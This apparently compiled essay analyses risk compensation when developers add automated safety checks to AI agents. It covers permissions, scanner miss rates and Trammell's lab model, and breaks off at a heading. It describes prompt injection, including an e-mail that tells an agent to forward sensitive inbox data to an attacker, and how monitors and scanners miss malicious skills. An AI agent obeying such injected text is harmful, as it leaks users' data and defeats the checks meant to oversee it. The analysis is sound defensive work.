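# Risk compensation when developers adopt automated safety checks for AI systems

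## Automated checks on AI agents and the permissions developers give them

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer, or has made it seem safer. The textbook case is a driver who goes faster because the car has better brakes. Something similar could happen with developers who build AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a command line, a browser or an e-mail account. Many of these developers run automated checks, which are programs that inspect an AI system or its actions and report or block what they judge dangerous. A check should make the agent safer, but it may also make the developer more willing to give the agent a password, leave it running overnight or connect it to a live customer database. Those added risks would cancel some of the safety gained, possibly all of it.

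### How an agent works and how a developer sets its freedom

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model working in a loop. At each step, the model either replies in text or calls a tool, whose output is added to the text the model is working from, and the model then picks its next step. No person has to review anything between steps. The loop also has a built-in weakness, because a web page or e-mail that the agent reads enters the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. An attacker can hide commands in such a page, hoping that the agent follows them. This is called prompt injection.

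How much damage a hijacked or mistaken agent can do depends on its permissions, how long it runs unsupervised and the stakes of its tasks. The developer first decides which tools the agent gets. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guidance page from a large open-source security community, gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has picked a plugin that can also send them. A malicious e-mail then tells the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have stopped this attack by choosing a plugin that only reads, by logging in with read-only rights, or by making the user press "send" on every draft. Excessive agency ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications and third in the edition OWASP (2026) announced in September.

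Read access and write access are best decided separately. An agent that recommends products may only need to read one table of a database, and a login that also lets it insert, change and delete records adds risk without helping it do the job. Read access also carries risk, because an agent that can read secrets and reach the internet can leak them, which is one reason to control network access separately. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps the network off in its standard local mode unless the developer turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

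Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings that control what Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can do without asking the user. In the strictest everyday setting, the agent can read files freely but must ask before doing almost anything else. A looser setting lets it edit files and run common file commands without asking. The loosest allows almost every action without review, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user.

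Developers do not always get the setting they think they chose. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes let an automated reviewer decide without telling the user. In one trial it created an e-mail draft that way. They also cite older research in which people overwhelmed by permission prompts granted too much, so a strict setting can become lax in practice if it produces too many prompts.

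The longer an agent runs, the more actions it can take before a person looks. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. These are a model's guesses about actions seen in isolation, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they show how much the stakes can differ between agents with similar tools.

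### What the checks inspect, and when

The earliest checks read an agent's code before anyone runs it. A linter searches source code for patterns that tend to cause trouble, and a static scanner searches it for security flaws. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a static scanner for agents. The scanner treats text from users and models as untrusted, follows it through each function and flags it if it can reach a command that executes code. It also checks configuration files for exposed passwords and needlessly broad file access. On 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, whereas Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 and raised none. Zhang and colleagues created both the scanner and the test, which probably inflates the result. The scanner cannot follow data from one function into another, and it does not try out any attacks.

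Other scanners inspect parts that the developer got from someone else, such as skills and tool servers. A skill is an add-on package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, usually through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One scanner catalogued in *MCP-DPT* (2026) checks tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the tools are used. Malicious skills are hard to detect because the harmful part may be a sentence of ordinary English. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best existing scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious skill tasks, and VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, flagged none.

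Some scanners therefore run the add-on in a closed environment and monitor what it does. The scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) detected all nine vulnerable servers when it ran them. When it only read their code, it detected both of the servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not yet parse properly. Running the code can also miss a malicious add-on, which may do nothing suspicious during the few minutes of a test.

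Some automated checks run while the agent works. In Codex, a developer can have a second agent review the first agent's requests to go beyond its set limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a compact record of the conversation and the exact action proposed, then allows or denies the action with a reason. Codex aborts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The reviewer never sees routine actions inside the limits. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about the software, because the limits don't change, but it doesn't address how developers will use an agent that no longer interrupts them.

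A reviewer that is itself a language model can make a bad action less likely but cannot rule it out. Fixed rules can do better when someone can write them down. Hong and colleagues describe an airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it was only in the agent's written instructions. A few lines of ordinary code in the cancellation tool would have made the error impossible. Across three test suites for agents with narrow jobs, they judged that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements, nearly always with simple checks. That figure probably does not apply to a coding agent that can run any command, since nobody can list in advance everything it should refuse.

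A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this technical boundary from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Unlike a classifier, which judges whether an action is dangerous, a sandbox blocks any action outside its boundary. It is an unusual case for the study of risk compensation because it both restricts the agent and gives developers a reason to relax other restrictions. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents it this way, as a boundary within which the agent can "work more freely".

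Dashboards are the last step in the chain. They summarize scan and test results as counts, grades or charts, often for a manager who will never open the code. Because a dashboard only displays these results, it cannot be more reliable than the checks that produce them.

### Blocking and informing

Some checks stop a harmful action, and others only report it to a person. Often the same check can do either, depending on a setting. The scanner that Zhang and colleagues built sorts its findings by confidence into tiers labelled BLOCK, WARN and INFO, and hides those with the lowest confidence. With the same scan, a developer can either have serious findings fail the automated build, which keeps the code from being released, or just send the findings to a security page and carry on.

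A blocking check works even if the developer has forgotten it exists, while an informing check protects people only if someone reads its report and acts on it. OWASP makes a related point about logging and monitoring an agent's activity, which it says can limit the damage from excessive agency but will not prevent it.

Blocking checks and informing checks could therefore pull a developer's behaviour in different directions. A developer who stops paying attention because of a blocking check is still protected from whatever the check catches. One who relaxes because a dashboard exists, and then stops reading it, is less careful and gains no protection in return. But an informing check can also make developers more careful, because serious findings give them a good reason to remove permissions. A blocker that quietly handles every problem gives them less reason to rethink anything. This reasoning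 is based on how the tools work, and studies of actual behaviour could overturn it.

### Miss rates, false alarms and what remains

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. A runtime check blocks 18 of the dangerous actions and lets 2 through. Its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, is 2 out of 20, or 10%. It also blocks 49 harmless actions, so its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. The residual risk is what remains after the check, which in this example is the two dangerous actions it let through and whatever damage they do.

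Suppose that 10 of the 20 dangerous actions were deletions, and that the task never required deleting anything. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task needs, so this agent could not have carried out those ten actions. With the same 10% miss rate, the check would let through one of the remaining ten, which would halve the residual risk without any improvement to the check. The residual risk can also rise while the miss rate stays the same. If the original agent ran for 5,000 actions of the same mix, ten dangerous ones would get through.

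Real checks are often much worse than this one. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested existing scanners and their own system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Miss rate | Harmless skills flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 54 of 80 | 68% | 17 of 60 | 28% |
| YARA pattern rules | 7 of 80 | 9% | 49 of 60 | 82% |
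| Cisco Skill Scanner | 7 of 80 | 9% | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 12 of 80 | 15% | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| System built by Truong-Le and colleagues | 12 of 80 | 15% | 5 of 60 | 8% |

Existing tools that miss few malicious skills flag more than half of the harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found the same trade-off, with scanners that raise few false alarms sometimes catching very little. Adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner increased both missed detections and false alarms here. Truong-Le and colleagues' system raises far fewer false alarms, but it isn't directly comparable with Cisco's because it uses a much larger model and also runs each skill in a sandbox.

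The false-alarm rates are an even bigger problem in practice because most skills are presumably harmless. If one skill in a hundred were malicious, a scanner with the rates of Cisco's default version would flag about 91 malicious skills and 5,445 harmless ones out of 10,000, so roughly one flag in sixty would be right. A developer who learns this from experience may well start to ignore the flags. *Context Matters* (2026) raises a similar worry about skill marketplaces. On one of them, Cisco's scanner flagged 14% of skills, while a classifier built on a language model marked 27% as suspicious.

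A miss rate also depends on the test used to measure it. Anthropic measured a 7% miss rate for auto mode on a set of synthetic attacks, but its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns against treating that as the rate on real traffic. An attacker who studies a particular scanner can presumably raise its miss rate, and ordinary work by a well-behaved agent may contain very few of the cases in the test.

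### Separating the check's effect from everything else

Comparing developers who use automated checks with those who don't would reveal little about risk compensation, even if the agents with checks had more freedom. The freedom may have come first, as when a team installs a scanner because it has connected an agent to its production database. Better models could produce the same pattern, since a team that trusts a new model with longer tasks may add monitoring in the same month. Anthropic's study found that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, but that figure doesn't show how much freedom those agents would have had without safeguards.

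Testing for risk compensation means comparing what the same developer would let the same agent do on the same task with and without the automated check. If the developer would have allowed the same permissions, run length and stakes without the check, there is no risk compensation, however reckless the settings are. If the developer would have allowed less, the risk from the extra freedom has to be weighed against the safety gained from the check.

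## What risk compensation is and how to calculate it

Researchers don't quite agree on what "risk compensation" covers. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described it as people "using up" extra safety by acting more riskily. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) defines it more strictly, as one behaviour lowering the objective probability of a bad event and inducing another behaviour that raises it. In that study, wearing a mask lowers the risk of infection and standing closer raises it. For a developer, the equivalent could be installing a runtime check and then giving the agent write access to a database.

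A check that doesn't actually reduce risk can still make a developer less cautious, but the strict definition doesn't count this as risk compensation. *When I Was Circumcised I Was Taught Certain Things*, a study of HIV prevention in Kenya, uses a broader definition that includes responses to perceived changes in risk. This definition suits AI agents better because developers seldom know exactly how well a check works.

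Some researchers dislike the term "risk compensation". *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter of Leonard Evans's book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, proposes "human behavior feedback" instead. Evans objected that "compensation" covers only part of what people do, since some safety measures make them more careful, and that the word implies an explanation nobody has established. The first objection is fair, so any formula for the effect has to allow for people becoming more careful. The second is much weaker if the term describes only what people do and not why they do it.

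### Ideas that people confuse with it

Suppose a developer installs a check on the actions of an agent that answers customers' emails, and because of the check, lets the agent issue refunds too. This is risk compensation, whether or not the decision was sensible.

Risk homeostasis is a theory about how far such behaviour goes. According to the psychologist Gerald Wilde, people accept a target level of risk in exchange for the benefits of an activity, and they adjust their behaviour whenever the risk they perceive differs from that target. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends on this target alone. His account in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat, which returns a house to the set temperature after any disturbance, so the average changes only when the setting does. Under this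 theory, better brakes would have no lasting effect on accidents per hour of driving. Similarly, the developer of the e-mail agent would keep giving it more freedom, perhaps letting it delete accounts as well, until the danger felt as great as it did before the check.

Many road-safety researchers reject risk homeostasis, the theory that people aim for a constant level of risk, but people can compensate without such a target. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, give the example of trapeze artists, who attempt riskier manoeuvres when there is a net. This shows that the net affects what they do, but not that they aim for a constant level of danger. Testing for homeostasis also requires a measure of perceived risk, which is why Aranguren and colleagues asked people how likely they thought infection was. Other authors conflate compensation with homeostasis.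 *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on AI safety, remarks in passing that operators "use safety technology to equalize their risk tolerance". That is a claim of homeostasis, which needs much more support than the claim that operators take somewhat more risk.

Moral hazard is about who pays for the damage. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021) explain in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* that economists later used it for the risks that arise when insurance changes people's behaviour without the insurer detecting it. One of the paper's examples is an owner who declines to install expensive fire protection because insurance would cover a fire. A contractor might let the e-mail agent issue large refunds because the client has to pay for any mistakes. This can happen without any safety measure, whereas a driver who speeds because of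 better brakes is responding to one and could still be hurt in a crash.

*Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, a paper on using search engines to detect illness, treats moral hazard and risk compensation as synonyms. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Making the contractor pay for bad refunds would reduce moral hazard, but it wouldn't help a developer who already bears the losses and has misjudged the check.

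Automation complacency means monitoring a system less carefully because a machine is also monitoring it. A complacent developer leaves the agent's permissions unchanged but stops reading its outgoing e-mails closely. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) raises a related worry that safety engineers who start from an AI-generated analysis may anchor on it and be less likely to find hazards it leaves out. In both cases, harm can increase without anyone deciding to take more risk.

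False assurance is having more confidence in a system's safety than a check's result supports. For example, a developer has false assurance if they conclude from a clean scan of an agent's code that the agent will resist malicious e-mails, which the scan never tested. False assurance can lead to risk compensation, but a developer can also have it without changing their behavior. Risk compensation can also occur without false assurance, as when a developer knows a check's miss rate exactly and still decides that more freedom is worth the risk.

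In psychology, moral licensing is the tendency to feel entitled to behave worse after behaving well. A developer who has spent a tedious afternoon installing a scanner might feel responsible enough to skip an overdue change of the agent's passwords. This comes from the developer's opinion of themselves, not a judgement about danger, so it could happen even if the scanner had nothing to do with passwords.

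Crowding out happens when other people's safety work replaces one's own. If the company that makes the model adds a filter against prompt injection, the developer may cancel a filter they had planned to write. In *Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 essay, the economist Philip Trammell uses "crowding out" for cases where outside safety work leads an AI lab to do less safety work itself, and reserves "risk compensation" for riskier use of the technology. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that, because of crowding out, outsiders who do the same kind of safety work as AI companies usually change the overall level of safety very little.

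### The offset and the break-even point

An agent's expected harm equals its exposure multiplied by the harm per unit of exposure. Exposure means use weighted by stakes, so it doubles if the agent handles twice as many e-mails, or the same number with twice as much at stake. Let *d* be the share of harm that a check blocks, and let *g* be the factor by which exposure grows because of the check. Compared with its old level, harm is then multiplied by

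*g*(1 − *d*).

The check and the extra exposure cancel out when this equals 1, so the break-even point is

*g* = 1/(1 − *d*).

The offset is the share of the safety gain that the extra exposure cancels. With unchanged exposure, the check would cut harm by *d*. The actual cut is 1 − *g*(1 − *d*). Subtracting the actual cut from *d*, and dividing the result by *d*, gives

offset = (1 − *d*)(*g* − 1)/*d*.

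Suppose a check blocks 80% of harm, so *d* = 0.8. If exposure doubles, 40% of the original harm remains. Harm has fallen by 60% instead of 80%, so the offset is 25%. If exposure grows fivefold, harm returns to its original level and the offset is 100%. If exposure grows tenfold, harm is twice its original level and the offset is 225%.

| Share of harm blocked (*d*) | Break-even growth in exposure (*g*) | Harm remaining if exposure doubles | Offset if exposure doubles |
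|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 5 times | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 10 times | 20% | 11% |
| 95% | 20 times | 10% | 5% |
| 99% | 100 times | 2% | 1% |

Doubling exposure cancels the benefit of a mediocre check but matters little with an excellent one. But modest increases multiply, so a developer who lets the agent run twice as long on tasks with two and a half times the stakes has five times the exposure.

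Evans used an equivalent formula for roads, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + *f*) times the change engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour. His *f* is the offset with the opposite sign, so an offset of 25% corresponds to *f* = −0.25. A value below −1 means that the measure makes safety worse, and a positive value means that people become more careful. The e-mail agent could have a positive *f* if the developer sees blocked attempts to leak addresses in the check's log and halves the agent's exposure. With *d* = 0.8, only 10% of the original harm would remain, and the offset would be −12.5%.

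Evans wrote in *Traffic Safety and the Driver* that it is "exceedingly improbable" that *f* is exactly zero for any measure people are aware of. Aranguren and colleagues criticise earlier debates for treating risk compensation as all or nothing. It is therefore more useful to ask how much developers compensate than whether they do.

*d* measures the share of harm that a check prevents, so estimating it requires knowing how much damage each action would do. Subtracting the miss rate from 100% gives only the share of cases blocked. Suppose that the earlier check blocked 18 of 20 dangerous actions, but each of the two it missed would do ten times as much damage as each of the others. The check then blocks 18 units of damage out of 38, so *d* is about 0.47. The break-even point is 1.9 times the old exposure, rather than the 10 times that a 10% miss rate suggests. The gap could well be this large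 in practice if the most damaging attacks are also the best disguised.

The formula also assumes that the check works as well on the added tasks as on the old ones. If it blocks 80% of harm on the old tasks but only 50% on an equal amount of new exposure, doubling exposure leaves 70% of the original harm instead of 40%. The offset is then about 63% instead of 25%. Developers who give an agent new tools should probably expect the check to block a somewhat smaller share of harm, because it may never have been tested with those tools.

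Counting harm per action can hide risk compensation. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde imagines a cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers respond by smoking twice as much, so each smoker's risk stays the same. Fewer people quit and more people start, so smoking kills more people overall. Wilde assumes this response and does not demonstrate it, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. If a check blocks half of all incidents and the agent then takes twice as many actions, incidents per thousand actions fall by 50%, but the total number of incidents stays the same.

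### When a developer overestimates the check

How much extra freedom a developer gives an agent depends on how effective they think the check is. Suppose the check blocks 80% of harm, but the developer believes it blocks 95%. If the developer behaves as Wilde's theory predicts and restores the old level of perceived risk, exposure grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.95), or twentyfold. The developer thinks harm is back at its original level. But the check lets through a fifth of the potential harm, so actual harm is 20 × 0.2, or four times its original level, which is an offset of 475%.

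Suppose a check blocks a share *d* of harm, but the developer believes it blocks a share *b* and increases exposure until perceived risk returns to its original level. Harm is then multiplied by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *b*). If the check blocks 80% and the developer believes it blocks 95%, harm quadruples, because the check lets through 20% of potential harm instead of the expected 5%. If the developer believed it blocked 99%, harm would rise twentyfold. A developer who thought the same check blocked only 50% would double exposure and end up with 40% of the original harm.

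Few developers would multiply an agent's exposure by twenty. A developer who wrongly believed the check was 95% effective but only doubled exposure would also be left with 40% of the original harm. Overestimating a check does damage only to the extent that the developer acts on the overestimate.

Such overestimates are a familiar worry in medicine. Maxin (2016) notes that a partially protective vaccine may be much less effective than people believe. The Kenyan study describes a similar concern that some men might mistake circumcision for complete protection against HIV, when it cuts their risk of catching the virus through unprotected vaginal sex by about 60%. The wording of a software scan result could lead developers to make the same kind of mistake.

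Wilde expected experience to correct most mistakes. If drivers misjudge a new safety measure, the accident rate changes until they notice and adjust. Actual risk stays away from the target only if people consistently misjudge it, just as a thermometer that always reads too high keeps a house too cold. Developers may get this feedback late or never. A leak of customers' addresses can go unnoticed for months, and a long run without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. Renaud and Warkentin see a similar difficulty in computer security generally. Almost everyone has personal experience of traffic, but many people understand information technology poorly, and perhaps nobody can calculate its risks accurately.

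### Hard cases

Some developers would have used no checks. Suppose one of them has already given the e-mail agent full access to the company's accounts when the platform turns on a check by default. If the developer changes nothing, *g* is 1, the offset is zero and harm falls by the full *d*. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) describes a parallel in HIV prevention. PrEP is medication that uninfected people take to avoid HIV. For people who weren't using condoms anyway, it simply added protection, and critics' fear that users would give up condoms didn't apply.

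Rojas Castro and colleagues also distinguish risk compensation from disinhibition, in which people lose their self-restraint, for instance because they are drunk. A team that panics the night before a launch and gives an agent every permission is probably showing disinhibition, even if it has a scanner installed.

A developer who replaces human review with a scanner is harder to classify, because the agent keeps the same tools and tasks but runs unsupervised for longer. That added freedom counts as risk compensation if the scanner is the reason for it. Let *r* be the share of harm that the human reviewer caught. Replacing the reviewer multiplies harm by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *r*), so harm stays the same if the scanner catches the same share as the reviewer did (*d* = *r*).

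Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues (2017), in *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?*, derived the same rule for HIV prevention among sex workers in Johannesburg. They multiplied the protection condoms give by the share of the time people used them. If PrEP gives at least that much protection, condom use could drop to zero without raising the risk of HIV. Consistency matters just as much in human review. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harm when paying attention, but pays attention to only half of the agent's work. Review then blocks 45% of harm, and replacing it with a scanner that blocks 60% cuts harm to about 73% of its previous level. Keeping both would have cut it to 40%, if their misses are unrelated, so dropping review offsets about 55% of the scanner's benefit. If the reviewer had always paid attention, switching to the same scanner would have quadrupled the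 harm.

A check can also lead a company to launch a product that would not otherwise exist, such as an agent with access to customers' bank accounts. This is risk compensation, because the company takes a new risk as a result of a safety measure. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, a post about a model of competition between AI developers, likewise says that some risk compensation occurs if a safety improvement prompts researchers to develop new technologies.

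The offset formula does not work when applied to such a product alone, because its exposure used to be zero. That makes *g* infinite and leaves no earlier harm for the check to reduce. One solution is to count all the company's agents together. Suppose its existing agents have 100 units of exposure, the new product adds 150, and the check blocks 80% of harm from both. Exposure grows by a factor of 2.5, harm falls to half its old level, and the offset is 37.5%. If the company had no agents before, it is better to estimate the new harm in absolute terms and compare it with the harm customers would have faced otherwise, since some of them might have given their bank passwords to a less careful competitor.

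## Arguments that a safety measure can make the outcome worse

Developers who take more risk after installing a check may still end up safer than before, but some theorists argue that safety work can do net harm even when nobody misjudges how well it works. Philip Trammell derives this from a small model of an AI lab, and three philosophers from the story of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Both arguments are about catastrophes from very powerful AI, so they may not apply to a developer deciding whether an e-mail agent can issue refunds.

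### Trammell's model of a lab

In *Notes on risk compensation*, people outside an AI lab first do some amount of safety work, *S*. The lab sees how much they did and then chooses *C*, which measures how capable its AI system is and how widely the lab deploys it. *C* = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is

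*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*).

More capability lowers survival and more safety work raises it. Doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The lab gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there isn't. Here *k* is how much better the lab considers life without the system than a catastrophe. Capability adds to the payoff one for one because Trammell measures it by how much the lab benefits. The lab therefore maximises

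e^(−*C*/*S*)(*C* + *k*).

At the best choice of *C*, the derivative is zero:

e^(−*C*/*S*)[1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*] = 0, so *C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is smaller than *k*, the lab stays at *C* = 0. Otherwise, survival is

*P* = e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

When *k* is positive, survival falls as safety work increases. For example, if *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the lab chooses *C* = 1, and survival is 0.61. With *S* = 4, it chooses *C* = 3, and survival is 0.47. If the lab had stayed at *C* = 1, the extra safety work would have raised survival to 0.78.

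With twice the safety work, the lab could have doubled *C* and faced the same risk as before. Instead it triples *C*, because it doubles *C* + *k*, from 2 to 4, while *k* stays fixed. If *k* were zero, *C* would exactly double and survival would stay at 0.37 regardless of the amount of safety work. Risk would then be constant, as in Wilde's theory, although nobody in the model is aiming for a target level of risk. Survival rises with safety work only if *k* is negative, meaning that the lab would prefer a catastrophe to going without its system.

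The extra safety work raises the lab's own expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89, because the lab values the added capability more than the lost chance of survival. So the work backfires only by the standards of someone who cares more about survival than the lab does. If outsiders value capability as the lab does but put *k* at 10, their expected payoff falls from 6.7 to 6.1. The work starts to lower their payoff at a *k* of about 6. One reader of the essay doubted that labs and safety researchers want such different things, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell agreed that such disagreement could matter more, but replied that the basic logic would still hold if the two sides' risk estimates differed only by a constant factor.

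### Why safety work can act like a price cut

Trammell also describes the lab as a shopper who wants both capability and survival and must trade one for the other. Safety work lets the lab have more capability at the same chance of survival. A lab that insists on a 61% chance of survival can have one unit of capability at *S* = 2 and two units at *S* = 4.

Trammell compares this to a government that pays for better carrot farming. Carrots get cheaper, and people will probably eat more of them, but they may eat more or fewer potatoes. Someone who likes a fixed ratio of the two in a stew will buy more of both, while someone who sees them as interchangeable will buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. A lab with a positive *k* treats capability and survival as fairly interchangeable, so when capability becomes easier to achieve,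 the lab accepts a lower chance of survival.

This result depends on how safety work affects the risk. In the formula, safety work helps most in absolute terms when the system is fairly dangerous, and it can't help at all at *C* = 0, where survival is already certain. Trammell also considers a different formula for the survival probability, *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S*, which can give a much smaller effect. With *k* = 1, raising safety work *S* from 5 to 16 leads the lab to double *C* from 1 to 2, and survival falls only from 0.80 to 0.75.

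Safety work can also reduce the sacrifice that survival requires, if it protects modest systems more than ambitious ones. Trammell recommends looking for work of this kind. An example might be a check that works very well while an agent can only read files but poorly once it can change them. This gives the developer a good reason to keep the agent read-only, whereas a check that works equally well at every level of freedom does not.

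### When the lab misjudges the safety work

The lab in the basic model knows exactly how much the safety work helps. If it instead always believes *S* is twice its true value, then with *k* = 1 and a true *S* of 2 it chooses *C* = 3, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. Doubling the safety work lowers survival to 0.17. Overconfidence makes survival much lower both before and after the doubling, but the doubling still cuts it by about 22%, the same proportion as in the basic model.

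Whether the lab misjudges the improvement matters more. If *S* rises from 2 to 4 and the lab thinks it has risen from 2 to 8, *C* goes from 1 to 7, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.17. Underestimating the improvement can make survival rise instead. If *S* rises from 4 to 16 and the lab thinks it has risen from 2 to 4, *C* goes from 1 to 3, and survival rises from 0.78 to 0.83.

Trammell concludes that safety work is most useful when people think it achieves less than it does. He mentions doing it secretly as an extreme case, but notes that a lab has to know about a safety technique to use it. For automated checks, a more practical lesson is that new versions should be described with particular care. A developer who has used a scanner for a year has probably adjusted to its faults, but announcing a "much improved" version could prompt them to give the agent more permissions.

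### The cap on useful capability

In the model so far, the lab can always benefit from more capability. Trammell considers this unrealistic, since even a perfectly safe system would reach a point where the drawbacks of more capability outweighed the benefits. Suppose this happens at *C* = 3, and *k* is again 1.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capability, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
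|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

Once the lab reaches the cap, it can no longer offset extra safety by taking more risk, so survival rises, but slowly. Survival returns to its *S* = 2 level only at *S* = 6, and it never quite returns to the certainty the lab had when the system was too dangerous to build.

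Aviation probably followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and very few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying attractive and so led to more crashes. Later ones made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly in response. Trammell thinks heroin is still at the stage where greater safety would make the outcome worse. It kills fewer people than alcohol, but if it were as safe as alcohol, so many more people might use it that it would kill more. He suspects that distance from the cap also explains why racing drivers appear to compensate more than ordinary motorists.

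Many ordinary agents already have nearly all the access that is useful to them. An agent that summarises e-mail gains nothing from access to the payroll database, so a better check gives its developer no reason to grant that access. For a general coding agent, though, almost any extra permission could be useful for some task. If Trammell is right, the same check should lead to more risk compensation with the coding agent than with the e-mail agent.

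### Are developers holding back?

One reader commented that the model applies only if safety concerns are holding developers back considerably. The reader didn't think this was true of AI companies and thought it might never be. If companies build whatever they can as fast as they can, safety work can't make them less cautious, so it only helps. Even among cautious developers, the reader added, the main danger would come from whoever underestimated the risk most, and safety research could reduce that danger by bringing developers' estimates of the risk closer together.

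Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024 and said he didn't know whether risk compensation would be large for AI. But he thought there was a good chance that labs would become more restrained. If a system promised enormous benefits along with a large risk, a lab might stop far short of what it would build if safety were no concern. Better safety work could then lead it to go much further.

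*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026 and that several rival leaders supported the idea. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Laboratory evidence doesn't suggest much natural restraint either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when it carried the highest personal risk, and those who were behind chose it more often.

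The reader's objection is weaker for ordinary agents, because many of their developers clearly are holding back. A developer who approves every command by hand, or refuses to connect an agent to the live database, gives up useful work for safety. A new check could easily lead that developer to drop the precaution.

Safety research can still reduce risk when labs respond to it by speeding up. In Gan's model, three labs race through a dangerous period of AI development, and labs that finish sooner have better odds of winning a commercial prize. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower this to 63% if the labs didn't speed up. But they raise the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Speeding up therefore cancels about 26% of the safety gain. With the larger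 productivity improvements that Gan tried, it never cancelled more than 34%.

Gan also tried a rule that sets the same share of computing power for capability research at every lab, at the level that is best for the labs as a group. That level is only 0.06%. When safety research improves, the share more than triples, yet the probability of catastrophe falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. A likely reason is that every lab in this model ends up at the same level of capability, so better safety can make the labs reach that level sooner but can't lead them to build something more dangerous. The percentages come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts.

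Fudenberg and Koh get an even more favourable result. In their model, a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily. If the threshold rises faster, two competing firms can more easily keep advancing along it together. They then use all the extra safety to increase capability and still face no risk. This result probably depends on a known capability level below which the risk is zero. Racing can also remain an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can increase capability.

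Timing also limits compensation. If the lab has already chosen *C* when the safety work arrives, the chance of survival rises. Trammell expects most real cases to fall somewhere in between, because people take time to respond, and the risk is lower until they do. A study that ends before they respond could therefore miss the compensation.

### The doomed climber

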